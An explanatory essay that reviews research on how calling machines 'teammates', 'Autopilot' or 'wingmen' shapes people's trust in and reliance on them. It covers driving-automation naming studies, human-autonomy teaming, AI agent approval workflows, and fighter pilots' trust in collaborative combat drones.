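People's interventions sometimes improved the agent's results and sometimes worsened them. In a task that involved planning a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary, and having people approve each step raised the share of correct results from about 5% to 22%. But when people could edit a sound plan for setting an alarm, the share fell from about 92% to 78%. These error rates are out of date because the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. People may still find plausible mistakes hard to spot, since seeing fewer mistakes also gives them less practice at catching them.

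Many people would rather not let a machine act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers and asked which, if any, they would use for tasks such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. For the same tasks, people refused all three in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice and in 38% when it would act for them. They refused all three in 27% of cases when the AI would draft a message that they could edit, but that question involved different situations. These choices were hypothetical, and people may delegate more when doing so saves them real work.

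In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a real agent and reacted in much the same way. They trusted it with advice and low-stakes tasks and felt little need to approve what it did there. With email, where the agent took a step they couldn't undo, their wish to approve its work clearly exceeded their trust in it. The students evidently trusted the agent to different degrees for different tasks.

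### The title or the workflow?

Some of these experiments changed only the machine's title, some only its workflow, and some both.

| Experiment | Title | Workflow | Reliance or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues | Varied | Same | No significant change |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Same | Varied | More agreement when the AI came first |
| Gor and colleagues | Same | Varied | Too little with suggestions, often too much with independent answers |
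| Saunderson and Nejat | Varied | Varied | Less persuasion by the robot in charge |
| Zhu and colleagues | Varied | Varied | More offers unchanged from the Advisor than revised after the Coach |

The workflow alone could explain most of the results from the bargaining game, because people who have committed to an answer tend to keep it. The radiologists were just as reluctant to revise their diagnoses, and nobody had called their AI a "coach", a label that may make comments sound optional.

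The evidence that titles don't affect reliance is weaker, because it comes mainly from the parts depot study, where the robot gave good information and students already relied on it heavily. A title might matter more when people are unsure whether a machine is competent. It could also affect reliance indirectly. A company that calls its software an employee may be more inclined to let it finish tasks alone, and staff would then rely on it more because its function had changed, whatever they thought of the title.

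A machine's official function can also differ from its real one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible step is only notifying its user, and that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. Users can blur the functions too. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves an agent's requests without much thought because of the rush to finish something, which brings the agent close to being the decision-maker even though it officially needs permission.

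## Does team language hide what a machine cannot do?

Team language could hide a machine's limits, but nobody seems to have tested whether the word "teammate" does so. The closest evidence comes from drivers who learned about the same partly automated driving system under different names. Those who learned about it as AutonoDrive credited it with more abilities than those who learned about it as DriveAssist, including some it didn't have. But the experimenters changed the emphasis of the training along with the name, and people learn something different from a product name than from a role.

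### Abilities that the word implies

Critics of team language worry about a particular kind of mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People expect a teammate to notice trouble, share their goals, back them up and admit ignorance.
2. When an organisation calls a machine a teammate, its users infer that the machine does these things too.
3. People who believe that a partner will do something stop guarding against the possibility that it won't.
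4. Many machines that organisations call teammates can't do these things.
5. Users therefore leave themselves exposed to some of the machine's failures.

At the airport, a human colleague who can't make out a cluttered image will usually say so. The program may return "let through" for that image as quickly as for an empty bag. A screener who thinks of the program as a teammate may take the lack of a warning to mean that the image was readable.

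She can make this mistake even if she knows exactly how accurate the program is. Suppose that a human colleague and the program each judge 80 out of 100 bags correctly. The colleague says "I'm not sure" about 30 bags, including 15 of the 20 he gets wrong. If the screener rechecks only the bags he was unsure about, she can catch up to 15 errors. If the program never signals doubt, the same habit will catch none of its errors. Yet if she were asked on a questionnaire how reliable the program is, she would answer correctly, and her trust would be rated as perfectly calibrated.

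Clifford Nass, whose desert-survival experiment made people feel like a computer's teammates, later joined Victoria Groom in challenging the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. In 2007 they compared robots with the qualities that, according to research on human teams, a good member needs, and argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. But they expected people to find such robots untrustworthy and reject them, which would be underreliance, whereas the five-step argument predicts overreliance, at least until something goes wrong.

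The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has also cautioned against treating AI as humanlike. He worries partly that designers may imitate people when they could build powerful tools that leave people in control.

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) question the idea that people and machines share goals. They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility. A machine may have some freedom in how it pursues its ends, but at least one person always chooses those ends, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. Most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer. For example, an AI "teammate" that drafts a clerk's letters could also send her manager a count of how many she finishes in an hour. On this view, calling a machine a teammate can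 hide whose interests it serves, even if the machine becomes more capable.

### When a machine might earn the name

Researchers who study human-autonomy teams, in which people and self-directing machines depend on each other's work, think some machines can deserve to be called teammates. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, list five things such a team needs. The machine must be able and allowed to act on its own, it must communicate, and its messages must let people understand what it intends. The people and the machine must also share an understanding of the task and of the team's strengths and weaknesses, and they must depend on each other. A machine that met all five would have many of the abilities that "teammate" implies.

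Thomas O'Neill and his colleagues used a looser definition when they reviewed 76 empirical studies. They required the machine to fill a distinct role that a person would otherwise fill, work interdependently with the other team members, and have some agency, which they judged on a ten-level scale of automation. A machine that only narrows the options for a person has no agency. One that proposes an action and carries it out once a person approves (level 5) has partial autonomy, and one that acts first and informs people afterwards (level 7) has high autonomy.

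A machine can pass this test and still lack the abilities the critics are concerned about. A program that moves bags along without human approval has autonomy, but it may never flag the images it can't read. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer agent took one of the three places in a crew flying a simulated drone. Crews with the agent performed as well as crews of human novices, but their members volunteered less information to one another. In related work, synthetic teammates were slower to respond to changes. Today's language models communicate far more readily than that agent did, so this gap may have narrowed.

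Greater capability can also make a machine harder to predict. Lyons and colleagues point out that programs trained by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, may be the most capable teammates and the hardest to understand. Their example is a Pac-Man program that ignores nearby pellets to move closer to a hostile ghost. People often predict what a human teammate will do by imagining what they would do themselves, but this would work poorly for such a program.

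Like the critics, Lyons and colleagues don't expect these teams to work without error from the start, and they want machines to detect and report their own limits. The two camps disagree mainly about monitoring. Lyons and colleagues argue that when a very independent machine works closely with a person, the person has to see it as humanlike and benevolent, or constant checking and second-guessing will disrupt the work. The critics argue that this checking keeps people safe. Who is right depends on how well the machine works. In their discussion of good machine teammates, Lyons and colleagues assume that the machine does its task acceptably, but an employer introducing a new system often can't assume that yet.

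The word "tool" can also mislead people, because a tool such as a hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up. If the airport's program sends bags through unless the screener presses a button, a screener who thinks of it as a tool may wait for a prompt when the program has already let the bag through. "Teammate" would at least suggest that the program does things by itself. People also don't always get the word from an employer. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers considered an intelligent technology they had worked with to be a teammate. Still, the screener can't learn from either word what the program does by itself and what it leaves to her.

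### One driving system, two names

A name can hide a machine's limits only if people infer abilities from it. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested whether drivers do this in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They trained 90 drivers from the Washington, DC area to use Super Cruise, a Cadillac system that steers and controls speed on certain motorways while the driver watches the road. The researchers covered the car's logos and never used the system's real name. They told half of the drivers that it was called DriveAssist and the other half that it was called AutonoDrive.

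Both versions of the training were accurate and included all the important safety information, but their emphasis matched the system's name. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and showed a driver with her hands in her lap, close to the wheel. In the AutonoDrive materials she was smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limits, which he read quickly and in a flat tone.

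After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions to them, such as a car in the next lane moving over or a deer walking towards the road. In all eight cases, the AutonoDrive group was still more confident than the other group that the system would avoid the crash by itself, although in most of them it probably wouldn't have. These drivers therefore had a poorer idea of which dangers to watch for.

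Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with the system on.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that lane lines must be visible (before the drive) | 96% | 76% |
| Knew that the system doesn't respond to vehicles at the sides (after the drive) | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that it doesn't respond to vehicles behind (after the drive) | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
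| Time with both feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took over five seconds to retake the wheel when the system switched off | 6% | 23% |
| Thought that the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

The difference in beliefs about vehicles at the sides is large, and with 45 drivers in each group, the true gap is probably at least 20 percentage points. The difference in slow responses is much less certain. Singer and Jenness's main comparison, with a four-second limit, showed no significant effect of the name and emphasis, and the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel.

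The AutonoDrive group took their hands off the wheel more often, but Super Cruise allows this. The group's mistaken beliefs are more worrying, because a driver who thinks the car responds to vehicles alongside has less reason to look for them. The group was also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the system.

The AutonoDrive group was more confident across a wide range of situations, including some the system could handle and some it couldn't. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in response bias (c) than a change in sensitivity (d′), which here is the ability to tell those two kinds of situations apart.

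Driving the car didn't correct these beliefs. After the drive, the groups differed on only three of the eight collisions, because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident while the AutonoDrive drivers' confidence had not dropped significantly. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a curve when its speed was set too high rose from 27% to 62%. They drove on an easy road with light traffic, so they rarely met a situation that could have proved them wrong.

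Although 42% of the AutonoDrive drivers thought the name exaggerated the system's abilities, the group as a whole still overestimated the system. Singer and Jenness suggest that a misleading name can influence even people who recognise that it is misleading. This may be so, but the drivers who thought the name exaggerated and those who overestimated the system most could have been different people.

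The experiment can't show how much the name contributed, because the pictures, the narration and the demonstrator's manner changed with it. The journal version, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), attributes the overconfidence to training that emphasises capabilities and plays down limits.

Some evidence suggests that an overly favourable introduction can be dangerous. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator experiment with a more automated car, in which drivers read material designed to raise or lower their trust. Those who read the trust-raising material looked away from the road more and were less likely to step in when the car's behaviour was questionable. In an emergency, they responded more slowly and were more likely to crash.

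### What drivers read into "Autopilot"

A survey can test the effect of a system's name separately from that of its training materials by giving people only the name. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five systems then on sale, all of which could steer and control speed but needed an attentive driver. Each person heard two of the names, chosen at random, with no brand or description. Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020) reports that people were most likely to consider each behaviour in the survey safe when the system was called Autopilot.

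According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Six per cent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

People were more likely to think they could take their hands off the wheel under the name Autopilot than under the other four names, including Super Cruise. But Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers when it couldn't detect their hands on the wheel, and Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a hands-on feature.

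But Autopilot was already well known, and some people may have answered from memories of news stories or advertisements about Tesla. An invented name such as AutonoDrive avoids this problem, so it would be useful to repeat Singer and Jenness's experiment with identical training under both names.

AAA's *What's in a Name?* (2018) reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The survey covered 1,003 drivers, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. The figure alone can't show how many would have expected the same from a system with a plainer name.

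Regulators have treated such names as a safety problem. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a decision that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

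A regulator would find it harder to object to "teammate" than to "self-driving", because a company that calls its scanner software a "teammate" promises nothing as definite. Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that a self-driving system is one whose user doesn't need to pay attention, and a court can compare a car with that definition.

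The vagueness of "teammate" also limits what we can learn about team language from the driving studies. "Autopilot" suggests that a machine can do a specific job, while "teammate" describes a relationship, from which people may conclude very little about the machine. Most people who read a description of an AI teammate in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues still saw it as a tool. The students tested by Harris-Watson and colleagues did attribute more agency to an AI "teammate", but people can believe that a machine makes plans without believing that it will signal when it is unsure.

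### From too much reliance to too little

A flattering description of a machine may eventually make people trust it less than an accurate description would. Singer and Jenness summarise a 2013 experiment by Beggiato and Krems on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Fifty-one people each read a description that was accurate, left out possible problems, or added problems that didn't exist. They then used the system on three simulated drives over six weeks.

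At first, people who had read the accurate or the overly positive description trusted the system more than those who had read the overly negative one. Over the following drives, trust rose among those who had read the accurate or the overly negative description and fell among those who had read the overly positive one, who ended up with the lowest trust. All three groups' beliefs about what the system could do became more accurate, so the last group's low trust probably reflects disappointment more than ignorance.

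Pranav Khadpe and his colleagues found something similar in 2020 with metaphors, which are closer to "teammate" because they also compare a machine with a person. A metaphor can imply little competence, as "toddler" does, or a lot, as "experienced butler" does. The researchers had 260 people use a conversational agent after seeing different metaphors for it. Hidden humans, who didn't know which metaphor each user had seen, helped to produce the replies, so the agent performed equally well under every description. Users judged it more favourably, and were more willing to use it again, when the metaphor had implied low competence. In a separate study, however, people were more attracted to trying an agent whose metaphor implied high competence. An impressive metaphor might therefore attract people to a company's agent but make them less willing to keep using it.

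Khadpe's group measured opinions and intentions, not whether people accepted right or wrong answers. But the airport example suggests how the same disappointment could affect reliance. For several weeks, the screener expects the program to warn her about unreadable images, so she overrelies on it and barely looks at the bags it passes without comment. Then a supervisor finds a knife in one of those bags. The screener learns that the program made a mistake and that it never signals doubt, so she now has reason to doubt every bag it passes. If she starts ignoring its recommendations, she discards 80 right ones in every 100 along with the 20 wrong ones. Someone who knew from the start that the program never signals doubt would have learned only that it had made one of its expected errors.

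Both predictions about team language could be right if people relied on a "teammate" too much until it let them down, and then rejected it, as Groom and Nass expected.

The second stage may never arrive if users don't see the machine's limits. Singer and Jenness also describe a study in which 15 people drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust settled after about the fifth drive, or three and a half hours, and they tended to forget limits they had learned about in training but hadn't encountered on the road. The DriveAssist group's growing confidence fits this pattern. A screener might use the program for years before it misses a real weapon, and could remain overconfident for most of that time.

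### Asking people what their AI teammate can't do

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people state an AI's limits differently when they are told it is a teammate rather than a tool. A recent related paper, *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat*, distinguishes language and role framing that encourage people to see an AI as human from the human qualities people actually attribute to it. The five-step argument needs this distinction because a label can hide a limit only from people who come to see the AI as human. But the paper measures willingness to work with an AI, which reveals little about whether people know what it can't do.

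The experiment with managers by Wiles and colleagues doesn't support the argument that team language hides what a machine cannot do very well. Managers missed more errors in drafts attributed to an "AI employee" than in drafts attributed to a tool, but they didn't seem to think the "employee" was more capable. A label can apparently reduce checking without giving people false ideas about a machine's abilities.

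Singer and Jenness's questionnaire could easily be adapted to test whether team language hides what a machine cannot do. Experimenters would introduce the airport program as a "teammate" or a "tool", keep every other word the same, and ask questions that have right answers, such as "Will it tell you when it can't read an image?", "Will it notice if you overlook something?" and "Will it object if you send the wrong bag through?" They would need about 390 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who answer such a question correctly. They would also need to include some images on which the program fails without warning, to find out whether people with wrong beliefs check less.

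The same test could show whether calling the machine a "tool" hides anything about it. Half of each group would work with a version that sends bags through unless somebody stops it, and the experimenters would ask all participants what happens if they do nothing.

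## What does the word "wingman" do to pilots' trust in combat drones?

No published experiment seems to have compared pilots who hear a combat drone called a "wingman" with pilots who hear the same drone called something else, so we can only infer how the word affects their trust. Officers say that pilots must come to trust drones as they trust human wingmen, but they expect training and shared flights to build that trust. The best evidence on how pilots judge several drones at once comes from a simulator study of 13 experienced fighter pilots. When one drone made a mistake, the pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly.

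### The wingman's job and the drone's

Fighter pilots usually fly in pairs or fours under a flight lead, who decides where the formation goes and what it attacks. A wingman holds position, watches the parts of the sky the lead can't see, attacks the targets the lead assigns and speaks up when the lead misses something. After landing, they review the flight together, and the lead can ask why the wingman broke left or held fire.

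A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) takes on some of this work. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) lists reconnaissance, electronic warfare, firing weapons and, at the very least, acting as a decoy. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, envisaged up to five drones flying with each fighter. The pilot might tell them to fly in a certain direction and look for certain kinds of object, without constantly steering them or operating their sensors, and she could take control if necessary. Kendall compared her to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football.

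The drones would do much of the flying that a human wingman does. Heather Penney, who wrote the 2022 report *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, expects them to navigate, fly and manage their sensors by themselves. She thinks designers should copy how human formations work together. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*, she told reporters that the Air Force was giving teaming too little priority. In her view, engineers had concentrated on replacing the pilot, one task at a time.

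A drone may also be far from the pilot. In one plan that Aerospace Testing International described in December 2025, the drones go with the pilot to the edge of the battle and then fly in to strike, while the pilot circles at a safer distance. Flight leads don't plan to sacrifice human wingmen, but an engineer at Lockheed Martin told the magazine that some missions may require strategic sacrifices of drones.

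| Duty | Human wingman | Collaborative combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Following the lead's instructions | Yes, with room to question them | Yes, for the commands it can accept |
| Carrying extra sensors and weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Watching the sky around the lead | Yes | Perhaps not, if it flies far ahead |
| Noticing the lead's mistakes | Yes | Only if designers build this in |
| Explaining its actions after the flight | Yes | Only as far as the software allows |
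| Acting as an expendable decoy | No | In some plans |

The word "wingman" therefore describes a drone's subordinate rank better than the rest of its job. Enemark quotes Penney as saying that pilots need confidence that drones will defer to them, as a wingman defers to the lead. But rank doesn't determine how much a drone may do before the pilot approves it. US policy requires that operators of such weapons be able to step in and stop an attack. Yet a vice president at the weapons maker Raytheon told an air show in 2022 that a pilot might send armed drones towards an enemy position and let them "just fire at will". The drones could be called "wingmen" in either case, but the pilot would have far less chance to catch an error in the second.

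A pilot who takes the word "wingman" literally could also expect the drone to give a warning that it doesn't give. The general worry is that team language hides a machine's limits, and it is more pressing here because pilots know exactly what a good wingman would have noticed.

### "Loyal wingman" and its successors

Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes Air Combat Evolution, a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find out how well pilots and AI trust each other in dogfights. The article applies the phrase "loyal wingman" to drones that would help fighters evade enemy aircraft and air defences. The US Air Force Research Laboratory already had a programme by that name.

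By 2022 the Air Force's plans referred to collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), though Ted Conklin, a technical director at Raytheon, noted in Defense News that people often called them "loyal wingmen". TWZ's 2025 article *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* treats CCA as the common name and "loyal wingman" as a description of the type. The Air Force was then developing two CCAs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The F stands for fighter and the Q for an uncrewed aircraft.

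The older phrase, "loyal wingman," is still in use. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page uses both terms, and Enemark prefers "Loyal Wingman" for British, European and American projects. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center is titled *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*. Some researchers use a third name. Myers (2025), in *Fights On*, describes work at the Air Force's laboratory on how pilots command "Autonomous Collaborative Platforms" in combat.

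Replacing "loyal wingman" with "collaborative combat aircraft" keeps the team language, since "collaborative" also suggests a partner. Dropping "loyal" is probably an improvement, because we call people loyal for staying with us when it would be easier to leave, and a drone that follows its instructions has made no such choice. But pilots will still hear "wingman" from colleagues and journalists, so the official name may make little difference to how they think of the machine.

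### As much trust as a human wingman?

Mark Jbeily, a US Navy lieutenant commander who teaches fighter tactics, told TWZ in 2025 that naval aviators will have to trust drones as much as they trust human wingmen. He said the wings on an aviator's chest show that the wearer has completed an established training programme and will behave in a predictable, standardised way. He wants the same from a drone, along with some insight into its behaviour and a thorough debrief on why it acted as it did.

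Jbeily thinks simulation can provide part of the experience, especially because a pilot may never see a drone that is dozens or hundreds of miles away, but he insists on some live flying. Navy crews already fire real missiles at target drones in training so that they will be comfortable with the weapons in combat, and he expects flights with CCAs to work similarly. The standard is still a long way off. Earlier the same year, a Marine Corps aviation officer had said that even keeping such drones from colliding with crewed aircraft remained a challenge.

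Jbeily uses the human wingman as a standard for the drone to meet, and doesn't suggest that pilots should trust a drone because it is called a wingman. A 2021 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute similarly argues that trust "does not come prepackaged in the hardware". It recommends certifying each combination of software, aircraft and mission separately, just as a pilot qualified to fly the F/A-18 still has to qualify for the P-8 patrol aircraft. It also calls for AI "humility", meaning that aviators should know which conditions strain the AI's judgement and how the AI will respond to them.

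How much pilots trust a human wingman depends on the wingman, however. In *Trust in Sensing Technologies and Human Wingmen* (2018), Lyons, Ho and colleagues asked 74 operational F-16 pilots, with an average of 1,700 flight hours, how much they would trust three kinds of human wingman. Trust was lowest for an unfamiliar, inexperienced wingman, higher for an unfamiliar but experienced one, and highest for one who was both familiar and experienced. A service that wants pilots to trust a drone as much as a human wingman would have to choose which kind of wingman it means.

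The choice also affects how testers should judge a drone. If they compare a new drone with a human wingman the pilot has known for years, the human will have an advantage unrelated to flying skill. The F-16 researchers suggest pairs of pilots who don't know each other as one fairer comparison.

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing, rather than as flying with a wingman. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might keep trusting it after it had acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, they would probably stop trusting it if it behaved the same way.

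Here, the role pilots perceive differs from the role presented to them. A lead who regards a drone as a beginner will presumably supervise it closely, but she may also excuse errors that should ground it. We can't tell from the interviews which would happen in the air, because pilots were describing how they expected to behave.

### Equal trust and unequal failures

A precise goal for how much pilots should trust drones would still be wrong if it ignored how drones fail. Suppose a lead has four wingmen, each of whom misidentifies a target on 5% of missions. If they are people who err independently, all four will be wrong on the same mission about once in 160,000 (0.05⁴). If they are drones running identical software, and whatever confuses one confuses the rest, all four could be wrong on one mission in 20. The average wingman is equally reliable in both formations, but a lead who treats agreement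 among four drones like agreement among four people will be badly overconfident.

These are the two extremes. Human pilots share training and can fall for the same trick, while drones with different sensors or viewing angles won't always fail together. A single trust rating can't capture the difference.

A drone can also be better than a person at one task and worse at another. It might hold an exact position for hours but mistake a civilian airliner for a bomber, so the pilot should trust it more than a human wingman with the first task and less with the second. Conklin advises in Defense News that early CCAs be given a fixed set of tactics for specific missions. This would make it easier for pilots to match their trust to each task, since testers can check a short list of tasks and pilots can learn it.

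Enemark worries more about too much trust than too little. In fast combat, a pilot might miss a civilian aircraft on the AI's target list, and the amount of data coming from the drones could pressure her into accepting whatever the AI recommends. He thinks this kind of forced trust probably explains some incidents in which operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it identified friendly aircraft as enemies. Patriot had not been presented as a wingman, so the danger would remain even if the word were dropped.

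Pilots can also come to trust a machine with a plain technical name. F-16s have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the same F-16 researchers, pilots have grown to trust it.

It is easier to trust than a drone wingman, though, because it has one job and does nothing until that job arises. Lyons and colleagues argue similarly in their review of human-autonomy teams that a pilot will readily accept an autopilot because its function is rigid and easy to verify, but would probably recoil if a drone replaced her trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. She would have to wonder whether the drone understands the threats as she does and will help when she needs it. If they are right, the word "wingman" could reduce her trust in the drone by reminding her of the person it replaced.

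### One bad drone among four

A lead pilot with several drones has to decide which of them to trust, and after one makes a mistake she may trust all of them less. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect. It is expected when people have system-wide trust, which means they judge the machines as a group, rather than component-specific trust, which means they judge each machine separately. Keller and Rice found the effect in 2009 in people judging simple gauges.

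Joseph Lyons and his colleagues looked for the pull-down effect among fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen current and retired pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each mission, the pilot watched four drones for errors and then chose one to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the missions, and all four drones worked perfectly in the other two.

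Mator and Piper explain in their design slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, that the unreliable drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each mission, the pilots rated their trust in the drones and how mentally demanding the mission had been.

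The unreliable drone added to the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. This isn't necessarily a benefit of trust, because a pilot who has stopped checking the drones will also feel less busy.

The null result doesn't rule out a small pull-down effect, in which pilots trust a sound drone slightly less because it flew beside a faulty one. Each pilot rated 12 sound drones that flew beside a faulty one and 8 that flew in faultless formations, but there were only 13 pilots. A simple comparison of each pilot's two averages would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if it were about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. Lyons told Dolan that the finding needs replication and warned against relying on a single study.

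The experiment with 161 students that Shaw reports seems to contradict this result. Students without accuracy information trusted a drone that was right 70% of the time about as much as three perfect ones. They could look at a photograph of each vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the drone's verdict of friend or enemy without looking, and they checked the photographs about equally often for all four drones. Only the students who had accuracy figures and feedback after every response gave the drones different trust ratings.

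Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) give an earlier, less encouraging account of the same four-drone design in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. They report that even with performance information, students who had an inaccurate drone checked more photographs, spent longer on them, and rated the accurate drones as less trustworthy. Both accounts could be right, because a student might trust the three good drones more than the bad one but still less than if all four had been perfect.

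### Pilots, students and the mistakes they could see

The simulator study had no group of novices, so it can't show whether the pilots' expertise explains the difference. Expertise could matter, because people who have spent years judging wingmen one at a time may well do the same with drones.

The pilots also had an easier task, because a drone falling behind the formation is easy to see and the battle manager told any pilot who missed it. All of the pilots therefore knew which drone had erred. A student without feedback could discover a wrong classification only by judging the photograph correctly herself, and she then had to remember which drone had made it. Her equal ratings may reflect not knowing which drone was faulty more than a tendency to hold one drone's errors against another.

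The pilots are better compared with the students who received feedback, and those two groups look more alike. Both could tell which drone had failed, and both judged it at least partly separately from the others. The remaining contradiction is that the informed students trusted the sound drones less, but 13 pilots are too few to rule out a similar effect among pilots.

The errors also differed in seriousness. A brief lag that the drone corrects by itself is weak evidence of whether its neighbours will hit their targets, while mistaking friends for enemies three times in ten is a much better reason to worry about the whole formation.

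And worrying about the whole formation is sometimes right. In both experiments the researchers had made the other drones reliable, so any loss of trust in them was a mistake by design. Real drones of the same type share software. Suppose that each drone normally makes an error on 2% of missions, and that one of them has just made one. The pilot thinks there is a 30% chance that the cause lies in the shared software, in which case the others will make the same error 40% of the time in these conditions. Her estimate for each of the others should then be:

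0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2% = 13.4%

She should trust them much less than before, even though she has seen none of them fail. But if a damaged sensor on one aircraft caused the error, her trust in them shouldn't change. She needs to know the cause to calibrate her trust, and a list of each drone's past accuracy doesn't include it.

Shaw also raises the possibility that trusting each machine separately is more accurate only when the machines have different functions. Separate trust makes even less sense for swarms like those in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024), because each machine coordinates its behaviour with its nearest neighbours, so a fault in one can change what the machines around it do.

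### A drone that states its intentions

A human wingman who says "I've got your left side" tells the lead pilot what he will do and whom it is meant to help. Designers can have a drone send similar messages, and Panganiban, Matthews and Long (2020) studied a simulated wingman that states its intention to support the pilot. Their question differs from the question about labels, because such a message describes what the machine is about to do, while the word "wingman" describes only what someone expects of it.

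Two other experiments suggest what effects these messages can have. In the first, as Lyons and colleagues summarise it, people read about robots with various stated social intentions, and judged a robot more benevolent and higher in integrity when its stated intention was to sacrifice itself for others. In the second, people worked with a route planner for a drone. When they could see why the planner proposed changing the route, they complied twice as often, and their trust in it no longer predicted whether they complied.

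The second result is more useful for a pilot. If the drone gives a reason such as "there is a radar ahead", she can check it and follow the good suggestions without having to trust the drone in general. She can't check a statement of goodwill such as "I will cover you", which would be just as reassuring if the drone's sensors were failing. Even the route planner's explanations might have led people to accept some bad routes, though, because people can comply more often without complying correctly.

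Another difficulty with stated benevolence, as Lyons and colleagues note, is that people who call automation benevolent may really be judging its designers. A pilot who believes that a drone would sacrifice itself for her is relying on a decision that a programmer and a commander made before take-off. They may have decided, with good reason, that the target comes first in some situations.

### Flight tests and the missing experiment

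Pilots have begun to work with these aircraft, but the published tests mostly show whether the technology works. In 2024, Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa flew two L-29 jets under AI control while a battle manager in a third aircraft chose their targets on a touchscreen. According to Aerospace Testing International, a typical command was "Hawk One engage adversary number two", and the AI then flew the jet and fired a virtual missile. The programme manager said that people were "currently crawling" in how they send commands to the AI. The team deliberately used only single commands, so the battle manager could not converse with the AI as a pilot would with a human wingman.

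In May 2026, General Atomics announced a test in which an F-35 controlled one of its MQ-20 Avenger drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The test was meant to refine the Air Force's plans for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). The company's announcement is good evidence about the data link and the software, but we can infer little from it about whether pilots would rely on the drone in combat, or whether they should.

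The nearest thing to a test of the word itself is the study of 13 fighter pilots. The researchers called some drones "SNAKE" and others "LION", and suggested that the two types had different capabilities, to see whether the pilots would then judge them more separately. Lyons was surprised that this had no apparent effect on the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. He thought the missions might have given them too little reason to care about the difference. This is weak evidence, because there were so few pilots and the names described types of aircraft rather than a role. Still, it suggests that pilots who can see how a drone flies may pay little attention to what it is called.

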